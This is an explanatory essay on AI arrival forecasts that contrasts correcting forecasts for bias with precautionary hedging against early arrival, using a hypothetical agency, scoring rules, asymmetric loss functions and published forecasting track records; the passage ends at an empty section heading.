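# Forecast bias correction and precautionary planning for early AI arrival

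## Two reasons to act as if AI will arrive sooner

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, such as doing nearly all the jobs that people now do remotely. Governments, companies and charities use them to decide how soon to have laws, safeguards or trained staff in place. People often advise assuming an earlier date than the forecasts give, for two different reasons. Some think the forecasts systematically place AI milestones too late, and they adjust the probabilities to compensate, which is called bias correction. Others accept the forecasts but think that being caught unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. They leave the probabilities alone and prepare earlier, which is called hedging, or precautionary planning.

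A hypothetical government agency needs safeguards ready before an AI system can replace nearly all remote workers. Its forecasters give that system a 50% chance of arriving within eight years. Two advisers, Ruth and Omar, both tell the agency to plan for its arrival in four years.

Ruth thinks the forecast is wrong because forecasters expect too little of AI. Todd (2026) reached the same conclusion about the preceding 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Ruth would put the date for a 50% chance of arrival four years away. Omar thinks the forecasters have done their job well, and he agrees with their 50% date of eight years. But the same forecast implies about a 22% chance of arrival within four years, and he does not want the agency's risk of being unready to be any higher than that.

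A bet would separate them at once. Ruth would take even odds on arrival within four years. Omar would want about 7 to 2.

Different evidence would also change each one's mind. If somebody showed that these forecasters' earlier probabilities had matched events closely, Ruth would lose her reason for saying four, while Omar, who already trusted the forecasters, would keep saying it. If the agency discovered that it could put its safeguards in place within weeks of a warning sign, at little extra cost, Omar would worry less about preparing early. Ruth would still believe that the 50% date is four years off, though she might agree that the agency could wait.

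OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a textbook chapter for business students, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the available information, and planning as a response to forecasts and goals. It adds that businesses often confuse the two. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: it may match what the forecaster really thinks (consistency), match what then happens (quality), or benefit the people who use it (value). Ruth's complaint is about quality, whereas Omar accepts the forecast and is telling the agency how to get value from it.

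### One forecast, many dates

The agency's forecast of "eight years" is the median of a distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible arrival date. The distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, and it has a spread of 0.9 on the logarithmic scale. Plotted in ordinary years, the curve rises quickly to an early peak and then trails off over decades.

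A quantile is the date by which arrival has a given probability, and the median is the 50% quantile. Omar uses the agency's quantiles as they stand. Ruth moves every one of them. The simplest correction that gives her a median of four years is to halve all the waits:

| Chance that the system has arrived | Omar's date (forecast accepted) | Ruth's date (every wait halved) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |
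| 20% | 3.75 years | about 1.9 years |
| 30% | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 50% (the median) | 8 years | 4 years |
| 90% | about 25 years | about 13 years |

The mode of the agency's forecast, the single most likely date, is only about 3.6 years away, although the chance of arrival by then is just 18%. The mean wait is about 12 years because the long tail pulls it up. A forecaster who fully believed this distribution could therefore give the expected wait as about four, eight or twelve years, depending on whether they used the mode, the median or the mean.

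Real forecasts have this shape. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known for expecting advanced AI early. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 10% to 90% range runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Todd points out that *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, also represented a modal forecast with a later median, though many readers took it for a sharp prediction. An early year in a headline may therefore simply be the mode of a forecast, rather than the result of bias correction or caution.

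*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) shows the problem with asking for a "best prediction" without specifying a statistic such as the mean or median. In its simulation, three forecasters predicted a volatile daily asset price. One knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean. Another always predicted 0.05, yet had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Reporting the median minimizes expected absolute error, but the first forecaster reported the mean, which differs from the median in a skewed distribution. The agency can avoid this problem by asking for the median or another specified quantile.

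### What it means for a forecast to be wrong

One early or late arrival does not prove a probability wrong, since someone who gives events a 30% chance expects some of them to happen. The usual standard is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events he gives a probability of 30% happen in the long run. This is a minimal standard, because, as Dawid notes, a weather forecaster could meet it by quoting the long-term frequency of rain every day, without indicating which days are more likely to be wet.

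The agency's forecasters give the AI system a 30% chance of arriving within five years. Ruth halves their forecast waits, which raises the chance to 60%. In terms of calibration, she is claiming that when forecasters like these say 30%, the event happens about 60% of the time. Dawid mentions a common suggestion to adjust a badly calibrated forecaster's probabilities before using them. For example, if it rains on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance, his 30% would be read as 20%. Ruth makes the same kind of adjustment, but upward.

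Forecast bias in AI timelines usually means expecting too little progress and so placing milestones too late. For example, if a forecaster expects the best model to score 40% on some test at the end of next year, and it scores 70%, then the forecaster's date for a score of 70% was too late. The word "conservative" can make the direction of this error confusing, because a conservative forecast tends to put arrival late, while a conservative plan has the safeguards ready early.

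### What it means for a plan to be cautious

Omar also needs a loss function, a rule that measures how bad each possible error would be. In Gneiting's general form, it takes two inputs, the action the decision maker chooses and the outcome that follows. For the agency, the action is the date it chooses to be ready by, and the outcome is the date the AI system arrives. The loss is asymmetric if being a year late is worse than being a year early.

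The planning date is the one with the lowest expected loss, so it depends on both the forecast distribution and the loss function. Planning for the median therefore assumes that having safeguards ready a year late is exactly as bad as having them ready a year early. It also leaves the agency with a 50% chance that the system arrives before the safeguards do. Omar's four years suits an agency for which being late is several times as bad as being early.

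None of this requires him to think that early arrival is likely. Forethought compares the position to that of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor would be irresponsible to carry on as if it will not erupt, even though it probably won't. The essay recommends hedging in Omar's sense, putting effort into early arrival "somewhat more" than "the raw probabilities would warrant", and it does so while accepting a broad forecast. (Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038.)

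Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on where to spend resources, similarly separates the probability of each arrival date from leverage, the good an action would do if AI arrived on that date. Because these are different quantities, the note is able to estimate leverage alone and set aside the question of likelihood.

### Why Omar should not borrow Ruth's numbers

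Omar would be stating probabilities he does not believe if he took the shortcut of giving the agency Ruth's forecast, telling it that the median is four years, and letting it plan for the median. The safeguards would be ready on the same day, but forecasters have long had a way to discourage such misreporting.

A proper scoring rule grades probabilities in such a way that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed because some grading systems of the time tempted forecasters to say something other than what they thought. For a single event, in the form that Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, use, the score is

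(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the forecaster's real belief is q, the score to expect is

(1 − q) × p² + q × (1 − p)².

Take the event "the system arrives within five years". Omar believes 30%, so q = 0.3. If he states 30%, he expects

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If he states Ruth's 60% instead, he expects

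0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.30.

Given his own beliefs, Omar expects a worse score if he reports any figure other than 30%. Under the same rule, Ruth, who believes the probability is 60%, expects her best score from reporting 60%. The formula doesn't include the harm from unready safeguards, so Omar's fear of it, however well founded, gives him no reason to adjust his answer.

(Brier's article contains the same 30% by coincidence. It rained on 3 of the 10 occasions in his example, and he worked out that a forecaster who said 30% every time would score 0.42. He added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the figure; on the scale above it is 0.21.)

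Jolliffe and Stephenson use "hedging" to mean stating a probability that differs from one's belief, which Omar has just declined to do. They think it undesirable for a score to reward this. Omar hedges only in the ordinary sense, by buying protection against an outcome he considers unlikely, and he still reports the probability he believes.

Under a proper score, Omar does best, given his beliefs, by reporting his honest 30%. If those beliefs are mistaken, his penalty can depend on which way they err and which score the grader has chosen. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that many proper scores penalize opposite errors unequally. The logarithmic score, for instance, penalizes a lognormal forecast more for having too small a spread than for having one too large by the same factor.

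### Correct, hedge, both or neither

Correcting the forecast and hedging against early arrival are separate decisions, so the agency has four options. In the table, as in Omar's usage, hedging means planning for the date by which arrival has a 22% chance.

| | No hedge: plan for the median | Hedge: plan for the 22% date |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept the forecast** | Median 8 years, plan for 8 | Median 8 years, plan for 4 (Omar) |
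| **Correct the forecast** | Median 4 years, plan for 4 (Ruth) | Median 4 years, plan for 2 |

Both adjustments can be right, since forecasters may well have placed the date too late and preparing late may well be worse than preparing early. An agency that accepts both arguments should plan for AI to arrive in two years, because that is when the chance of arrival reaches 22% on Ruth's corrected forecast.

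This makes the advisers' agreement less reassuring than it would seem to an official who hears "four years" from two independent experts. Four years is the right planning date only if just one of them is right. If Ruth and Omar are both right, it is too late, and if both are wrong, it is too early.

The two adjustments can also have opposite effects. Suppose the forecasters had predicted AI too early, and a sound correction doubled every wait, moving the median from 8 years to 16. Omar's 22% date would then be eight years away, the same as the original median, even though the agency had made one large change to its beliefs and another to how it plans.

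## Correcting forecasts that have placed AI milestones too late

Ruth halved the time to each milestone in the agency's forecast. To justify that, she needs a record of how earlier forecasts by the same people, or by similar forecasters, compared with what happened. She also needs a reason to think the current forecast has the same errors.

### Working out the correction

Suppose the agency's forecasters once gave dates for a short list of AI milestones, and AI has since reached all of them. The agency divides the actual wait for each milestone by the forecasters' median estimate. A milestone they expected in six years that took three gets a ratio of 0.5. The typical ratio for the whole list is also 0.5, so the milestones typically took half as long as forecast.

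An agency that trusted this record completely would multiply its new forecast by 0.5, as Ruth does. One that put the record down to luck would multiply it by 1. A few milestones are not much to go on, so the agency gives the record half weight:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

It then multiplies every wait in the distribution by 0.75. The median falls from 8 years to 6, the 10% date from 2.5 years to about 1.9, and the 90% date from about 25 years to about 19. The chance of arrival within five years rises from 30% to 42%, which is the chance the original forecast gave for arrival within 6.7 years (5 ÷ 0.75).

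Subtracting two years from every date would also bring the median to six years. But the original forecast gave a 6% chance of arrival within two years, and subtraction, unlike multiplication, would move that 6% into the past.

The agency could also apply its half weight by averaging the probabilities in the original forecast with those in Ruth's. That gives a median of about 5.7 years and a 45% chance of arrival within five. How the agency combines the forecasts matters much less than the weight it chooses, since that chance is 30% if it ignores the record and 60% if it trusts the record fully.

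### Early arrivals enter the record first

The agency could use its list safely because AI had reached every milestone on it. Most real records include some milestones that AI has not yet reached, and leaving those out can make a good forecast look too late.

If forecasters had given the agency's current distribution for each of 100 separate milestones, and it had been exactly right, AI would have reached about 30 of them after five years, half of those within 3.1 years. Anyone who looked only at these 30 would find a median wait of about 40% of the forecast median, and would wrongly move an accurate forecast earlier.

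In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) demonstrated the problem with a simulated forecaster who knew the true probability of every event. The forecaster's probabilities looked too low whenever Lehmann checked them before all the deadlines had passed. He then examined 2,018 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, and these had resolved early because the event had already happened. Including those 35 raised the apparent frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

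His remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is already known. Better still, forecasters can give a probability for each possible date, as the agency's forecasters do. After five years, the agency could then compare the 30 arrivals with the 30 it should have expected.

### What recent AI forecasts got wrong

Todd's scoring of forecasts over the past 18 months includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems with computer-checkable answers. He expected 97% in 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He had forecast faster progress on both tests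 than most of the panel.

The size of the error varied between groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public made the largest errors. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be too slow. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The leaders of AI companies made the smallest errors, mostly by being slightly too optimistic.

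Todd published these scores in October 2026, before many of the forecasts had reached their deadlines. The best score on a test never goes down, so a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong early, but one that is too high can't be until its deadline. An early count is therefore biased towards finding that people expected too little progress. This bias cannot explain a miss as large as 32% against 94%, but it is a reason not to treat the share of forecasts beaten so far as final.

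Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed a survey with a fixed deadline, in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Many were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task, and more cheaply, by 2030. Their median forecasts for five tests were mostly close:

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
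| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI singled out Cybench as the exception. It judged the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when the result was 66.3%, but the later revision to 72.6% makes that miss harder to overlook. The forecasters overestimated the result on SWE-Bench Verified. Their forecasts were worse outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the figure reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

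The survey's respondents, answering around the start of 2025, forecast the end-of-year FrontierMath result almost exactly. Todd answered months later and gave a lower figure for a date one year further off. Correcting the respondents' forecast for his error would have made it less accurate. The agency therefore needs the track record of its own forecasters, or of people who reason as they do. It can't work out how far to adjust their forecast from a general finding that "AI forecasts have been too slow".

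What the forecasters were predicting also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament and reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. But *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found no bias when it pooled all its questions. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. The agency is waiting for a system that can replace nearly all remote workers, and there is no record of forecasts across many events of that kind. Benchmark errors are probably the most relevant evidence available, but AI could do well on tests long before it can do whole jobs, which is one reason to give the record less than full weight.

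### A scenario that ran ahead of events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the predictions of *AI 2027*, a scenario they helped write that describes a very fast path to superintelligence. For each measurable prediction, they calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise 13 points by mid-2025, from 72% to 85%, but it rose only 2.5 points. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. Overall, they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in, and an August update from their organization, the AI Futures Project, gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%.

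Dividing a predicted wait by the actual pace of progress, as a fraction of the predicted pace, gives a corrected wait. An event the scenario placed two years after its publication would take about 2.7 years at 75% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this kind of calculation for the scenario's climax, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

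This doesn't contradict Todd, since AI can advance faster than most people forecast and still fall behind one of the fastest published scenarios. It also doesn't show that the scenario's authors placed their medians too early. *AI 2027* followed their most likely dates, which came before their medians, so they should have expected events to run somewhat behind it even if their forecast was accurate.

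### How much of the error will persist

Economists have much longer records to learn from. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) tests a rule that takes the average of several forecasts and adds half of that average's most recent error. The opening example uses forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953. Forecasts that were too high one month tended to be too high the next, and the rule cut the mean squared error from 150 to 103. A weight of about one half was also a good starting point for a quarterly survey of professional forecasters in the United States, covering unemployment, output and inflation.

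The agency cannot use this result to justify its half weight. Liu and Vasnev used one quarter's error to correct the next quarter's forecast, and most of the benefit was gone when they forecast four quarters ahead. The agency is forecasting eight years ahead. In one of their simulations, Liu and Vasnev made the errors much less persistent halfway through. From then on, adding back half the last error raised the mean squared error by about 11%, and using a weight estimated from the earlier data raised it by about 21%.

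So the agency has to ask why its forecasters were wrong. Todd traces many of his misses to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that, when steady progress follows a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. If the same mistake caused five misses, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, and the mistake will affect the next forecast only if the forecaster makes it again.

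### When forecasters have already corrected themselves

In 2021, Eli Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2060, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He and other forecasters then badly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. One group had expected AI to score 12.7% on MATH by the middle of 2022, but it scored 50.3%.

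In July 2022, in his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022*, Lifland moved his median to about 2050. Measured from that month, his expected wait fell from 38 years to 28, a factor of 0.74, which is almost exactly the agency's. He wrote that he was adjusting by intuition, according to how surprised he was, and he thought the method "very brittle". When a commenter suggested that so many errors in one direction were a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, he replied that a few results should not count for too much. An earlier analysis of AI predictions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that forecasters expected more progress than occurred.

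By April 2025 Lifland's median was 2031, about six years away. Somebody who remembered his misses of 2022 might have multiplied that wait by 0.75 and arrived at late 2029. But Lifland had already used those misses to move from 2060 to 2050, and had since moved much further for other reasons, including surprisingly high scores on later tests. The second correction would have counted the same errors twice. As it happened, his next changes went the other way. Corrections to his forecasting model, and then early results from a new one, had taken his median to 2035 by the end of the year. (Since AGI has not arrived, nobody yet knows which of these dates was best.)

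Results are already available for some shorter forecasts. After the MATH and MMLU forecasts he had commissioned badly underestimated progress, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022 for the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Both were near the middle, with MATH slightly below his median. Two results cannot establish that he was well calibrated, but they gave no reason to shift his forecasts upward again. Forecasters on another platform, Hypermind, answered the MMLU question about a month later than he did, and the result was still far above their predicted range, so an upward correction would have helped them.

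Todd says he had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If so, his FrontierMath miss is a reason to distrust his forecasts from August 2025, but no longer a reason to adjust his forecasts from 2026.

People can also overdo their own corrections. When OpenAI announced its o3 model, the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI found that the survey's median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. An outsider who raised the later forecast to correct for the earlier underestimate would have made it less accurate.

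A forecaster who has updated once may still not have updated enough. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, gives an example in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In January 2026 she forecast AI's time horizon at the end of the year, meaning the length of software task, in human expert hours, that AI can complete about half the time. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 because recent progress might have been faster. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, up from about five, and she changed her guess to more than 100. A further correction requires new evidence, and this result provided some. However, the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the year still had ten months to run.

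*Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a way to automate the same principle. The method estimates a model's recent bias and corrects for it only when the estimate is clearly larger than ordinary noise. For models whose errors persisted after a sudden change in the data, the correction improved a standard score for prediction intervals by up to 32%. Models that adjusted to the change by themselves had almost no bias after a step or two, so the method made no correction.

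The agency should therefore find out how its forecasters arrived at eight years. If they knew their record and had already multiplied a median of 10.7 years by 0.75, eight years is the corrected forecast, and the chance of arrival within five years should stay at 30%. Multiplying by 0.75 again would lower the median to six years and raise the chance to 42% without any new evidence.

### Whether the correction makes the forecast better

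Bias correction is meant to make forecasts more accurate on questions that were not used to work out the correction. In the agency's case, raising the chance of arrival within five years from 30% to 42% improves the expected Brier score if the true chance is above 36%, the midpoint, and worsens it if the true chance is below that. Ruth cannot defend her numbers by pointing to the damage a late start would do, because that damage does not affect the score.

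Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, applied this standard to a central bank. Some of the bank's forecasts tended to be too high when inflation was below its target and too low when it was above. Always raising the forecasts would have helped when inflation was above target but hurt when it was below. Seong and Lee tested whether several corrections reduced the typical size of the errors. Corrections based on how past errors carried over from one period to the next did so consistently.

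A method that can only move AI forecasts earlier would fail in a similar way. Todd's own findings include a correction towards later dates. He concluded that people would have done pretty well to expect what AI company leaders predicted in six months to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Lifland also pushes his model's dates later to allow for mistakes he hasn't found. He did the same in 2025, choosing 2030 for the arrival of a superhuman AI coder when his model gave December 2028. In the August 2026 update, he said that 2030 now looked closer to right.

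The agency would need to apply the same kind of correction if its forecasters had a record of predicting milestones too early. Suppose AI had progressed at 75% of the pace they predicted, so that past waits were 1.33 times as long as forecast. If the agency gave that record half weight, it would multiply its forecast waits by 1.17. The median would move from 8 years to 9.3, and the chance of arrival within five years would fall from 30% to 24%. An official who accepts the factor of 0.75 but would reject 1.17 on equally good evidence is basing the decision on something other than accuracy.

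Omar accepted the original forecast only because he thought it was sound, so he has no reason to resist a correction that passes this test. If the median should be six years, the date by which AI has a 22% chance of arriving is three years away, and he should tell the agency to be ready a year sooner than he first advised.

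## Setting a planning date when late preparation costs more

Omar would accept a 22% chance that the AI system arrives before the safeguards are ready. He chose that figure by judgment, but the agency can calculate one if it can estimate how much worse it is to be a year late than a year early.

### Deriving the rule

Let each year that the agency is unprepared, after the system has arrived, cost a. Let each year that it is ready too soon cost b, which covers such things as maintaining safeguards that nobody needs yet. If the agency is ready on date d and the system arrives on date T, the loss is

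a × (d − T) if the system comes first, and

b × (T − d) if the safeguards come first.

Nobody knows T, so the agency looks for the d with the lowest expected loss, averaged over every arrival date in the forecast distribution.

Suppose it has a date in mind and wonders whether to put it off by a day. If the system has already arrived by then, the delay adds one more day of being unprepared. If it hasn't, the agency saves one day of being ready too soon. Writing F(d) for the probability of arrival by date d, the delay is worthwhile as long as

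b × (1 − F(d)) > a × F(d).

For very early dates F(d) is close to zero, so delay is worthwhile. As d moves later, F(d) rises, the saving shrinks and the cost grows. The best date is the one at which they are equal:

a × F(d) = b × (1 − F(d)), and therefore **F(d) = b / (a + b)**.

The expression a × F(d) − b × (1 − F(d)) is the slope of the expected loss. This slope never falls as d moves later, so the expected loss is lowest where the slope is zero.

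If a year unprepared costs four times as much as a year of being ready too soon, the agency should accept a 1/(4 + 1) = 20% chance that the system arrives first. The 20% date in its forecast is 3.75 years away. If being late costs nine times as much, the figure is 10% and the date is 2.5 years away. With equal costs it is 50%, the median. Omar's 22% would be right for a ratio of about 3.5. (These ratios are invented, and whether the real costs are lopsided at all is a separate question.)

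The next table shows the agency's expected loss for several planning dates when the ratio is four. One unit is the loss from being ready one year too soon.

| Ready in | Expected years unprepared | Expected years ready too soon | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years (now) | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2.5 years | 0.1 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| 3.75 years | 0.3 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 years | 0.6 | 7.6 | 9.9 |
| 8 years (the median) | 1.8 | 5.8 | 13.0 |

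Planning for the median leads to a loss about 36% higher than planning for 3.75 years does, and is even worse than being ready today. But the loss hardly changes near the best date. An agency that plans for 2.5 years because it wrongly thinks the ratio is nine loses only about 3% more than it had to, so a rough estimate of the ratio is still useful.

### Newspapers, commuters and electricity

This is the newsvendor problem from inventory theory, in which a newspaper seller must decide how many copies to stock before knowing the demand. In the notation of *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024), each copy short costs c_u and each copy left over costs c_o, and the best stock is the quantile c_u / (c_u + c_o) of demand. If a shortage is four times as bad as a surplus, the seller should stock enough to meet demand 80% of the time. The agency's figure is 20% because its larger loss comes when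 the wait is shorter than planned, whereas the seller's comes when demand is higher than planned.

In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth used the same kind of reasoning to work out how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals. In modern experiments, people tend to order stock too close to average demand, even when the costs justify ordering much more or much less. An agency that made the same mistake would set its planning date too close to its median forecast.

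*The value of reliability* (Fosgerau and Karlström, 2010) applies the rule to a traveler deciding when to leave for an appointment. The optimal probability of being late is the cost of arriving a minute early divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of arriving a minute late. Earlier research on commuters had put those costs at roughly 1 and 4, so a commuter should expect to be late about one day in five, which matches the agency's 20%.

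Forecasters know the loss function as linear asymmetric loss, or "linlin" because it is a straight line on each side of zero. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derive its quantile rule and point out that it works for a distribution of any shape. One simply draws the curve of cumulative probability and reads off the date. (They use a for the cost when the outcome falls after the forecast, so their a / (a + b) is the same fraction as b / (a + b) here.)

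Because the rule uses only the probability of arrival by the planning date, the agency can ignore much of the argument about distant dates. If its forecasters doubled every predicted wait longer than eight years, the mean would rise well above 12 years, but the 20% date would still be 3.75 years away.

Moving the planning date from 8 years to 3.75 makes the agency's losses slightly less predictable. The standard deviation rises from 12.3 to 12.8 because the agency might have to maintain unused safeguards for longer. Yamaguchi, Yamaguchi and Hori (2023), in *Inequality for the variance of an asymmetric loss*, prove that adjusting a forecast to minimize the expected loss also reduces the variance of the loss, provided the forecast's errors are symmetric and become less likely as they get larger. Their example is a company that buys electricity ahead of time and pays one price for waste and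 another for a shortfall. The theorem doesn't apply to the agency because its forecast has a long tail on one side.

### The forecast does not move

Whether the agency chooses 3.75 years or 2.5, the median stays at eight years and the chance of arrival within five years stays at 30%.

Bias correction does change the forecast, and the agency can then apply the rule to the corrected forecast. Multiplying every wait by 0.75, as before, moves the 20% date from 3.75 years away to about 2.8.

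| Cost of a year late, relative to a year early | Chance of arriving first that the agency accepts | Planning date, median 8 years | Planning date, corrected median 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8 years | 6 years |
| 4 | 20% | 3.75 years | 2.8 years |
| 9 | 10% | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |

The agency should keep the ratio at four when it corrects the forecast. Raising the ratio to about seven and leaving the forecast alone would also produce 2.8 years, but the agency would then be overstating the harm of a late start to make up for a forecast it doesn't believe. It would still get the wrong answer to every other question that depends on the forecast, such as how likely the system is to arrive within five years.

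The correction also matters little for this decision. If the corrected forecast is right and the agency still plans for 3.75 years, its expected loss is only about 3% higher than at 2.8 years.

### When the decision is yes or no

Some decisions do not involve choosing a date. A road authority hears that ice may form tonight and must either grit the roads or leave them. Meteorologists have studied such choices since the early twentieth century, using what they call the cost-loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather center ECMWF, explains it as follows. Protection costs C whether or not the bad weather comes. Without protection, the user loses L if it comes and nothing if it doesn't. When the probability is p, the average cost of going unprotected is p × L, so the user should protect when

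p > C / L.

Richardson collects real values of C / L, including 0.125 for winter road gritting and between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchard owners. Given the same forecast of a 10% chance of a damaging frost, an orchard owner should therefore protect the fruit, while the road authority should not grit the roads.

The agency might face a choice like this if a contractor offered to stand by for the next five years and prevent the whole loss if the system arrived in that time. If the fee were 35% of the loss, the agency should refuse under its original forecast of a 30% chance of arrival, but accept under the corrected forecast of 42%. Richardson recommends that forecasters first correct any bias in the probabilities, and that each user then compare the corrected probability with their own ratio of cost to loss.

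The two rules are closely related. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows that linear asymmetric loss is a sum of many yes-or-no decisions, one for each possible threshold. The agency can ask, for each future day, whether the safeguards should be ready by then. If they are ready and the system hasn't arrived, the agency wastes a day's worth of b. If they aren't ready and the system has arrived, it loses a day's worth of a. In the weather problem, needless protection wastes C, and failing to protect when it was needed loses L − C more than protecting would have. Replacing C with b and L − C with a turns C / L into b / (a + b). With a ratio of four, the answer is no for every day before 3.75 years and yes for every day after.

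Users with different costs need different quantiles, so forecasters serve them better by publishing a whole distribution. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020) make this case for economic forecasts in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, noting that a single figure such as the mean suits only people with a narrow range of loss functions. A second agency with a cost ratio of nine could read 2.5 years from the same forecast that gave the first agency 3.75.

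### When a long delay is much worse than a short one

Under linear loss, the fifth year of being unprepared does as much harm as the first. If the agency expects the harm to accelerate, it could use LINEX loss, short for "linear-exponential", which the economist Hal Varian introduced in 1974. For a planning date d and an arrival date T, the loss is

c × [exp(k × (d − T)) − k × (d − T) − 1],

where c sets the scale and a positive k makes lateness the costlier error. (Christoffersen and Diebold measure the error in the opposite direction, so their coefficient is the negative of k.) The loss grows roughly exponentially as the agency gets later and roughly in a straight line as it gets earlier. With k = 0.5, being one year late is only 1.4 times as bad as being one year early. Being four years late is almost four times as bad as being four years early, and for eight years the ratio is about 16.

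The best date has a simple formula if the forecast is normal, meaning that it follows a symmetric bell curve:

d = mean − (k / 2) × variance.

For a bell curve with a mean of 8 years and a standard deviation of 2, k = 0.5 puts the planning date at 8 − 0.25 × 4 = 7 years. If the standard deviation is 4, the date is 8 − 0.25 × 16 = 4 years. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the safety margin, from one year to four. Under linear loss with a ratio of four, the margin would only double, from 1.7 years to 3.4.

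With either loss function, a fixed margin such as "always plan two years ahead of the forecast" is a poor substitute for calculating the margin. Christoffersen and Diebold found that when uncertainty was low enough, a fixed margin chosen to suit the average level of uncertainty gave a larger expected loss than no margin.

The agency's own forecast is lognormal, so the formula applies to the logarithms of its waits, not to the waits in years. This suits an agency that cares about ratios, for which being ready in eight years for a system that arrives in four is as bad as being ready in four years for one that arrives in two. With k = 2, the planning date is 8 × exp(−0.9²), or about 3.6 years.

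### Costs that are not proportional to time

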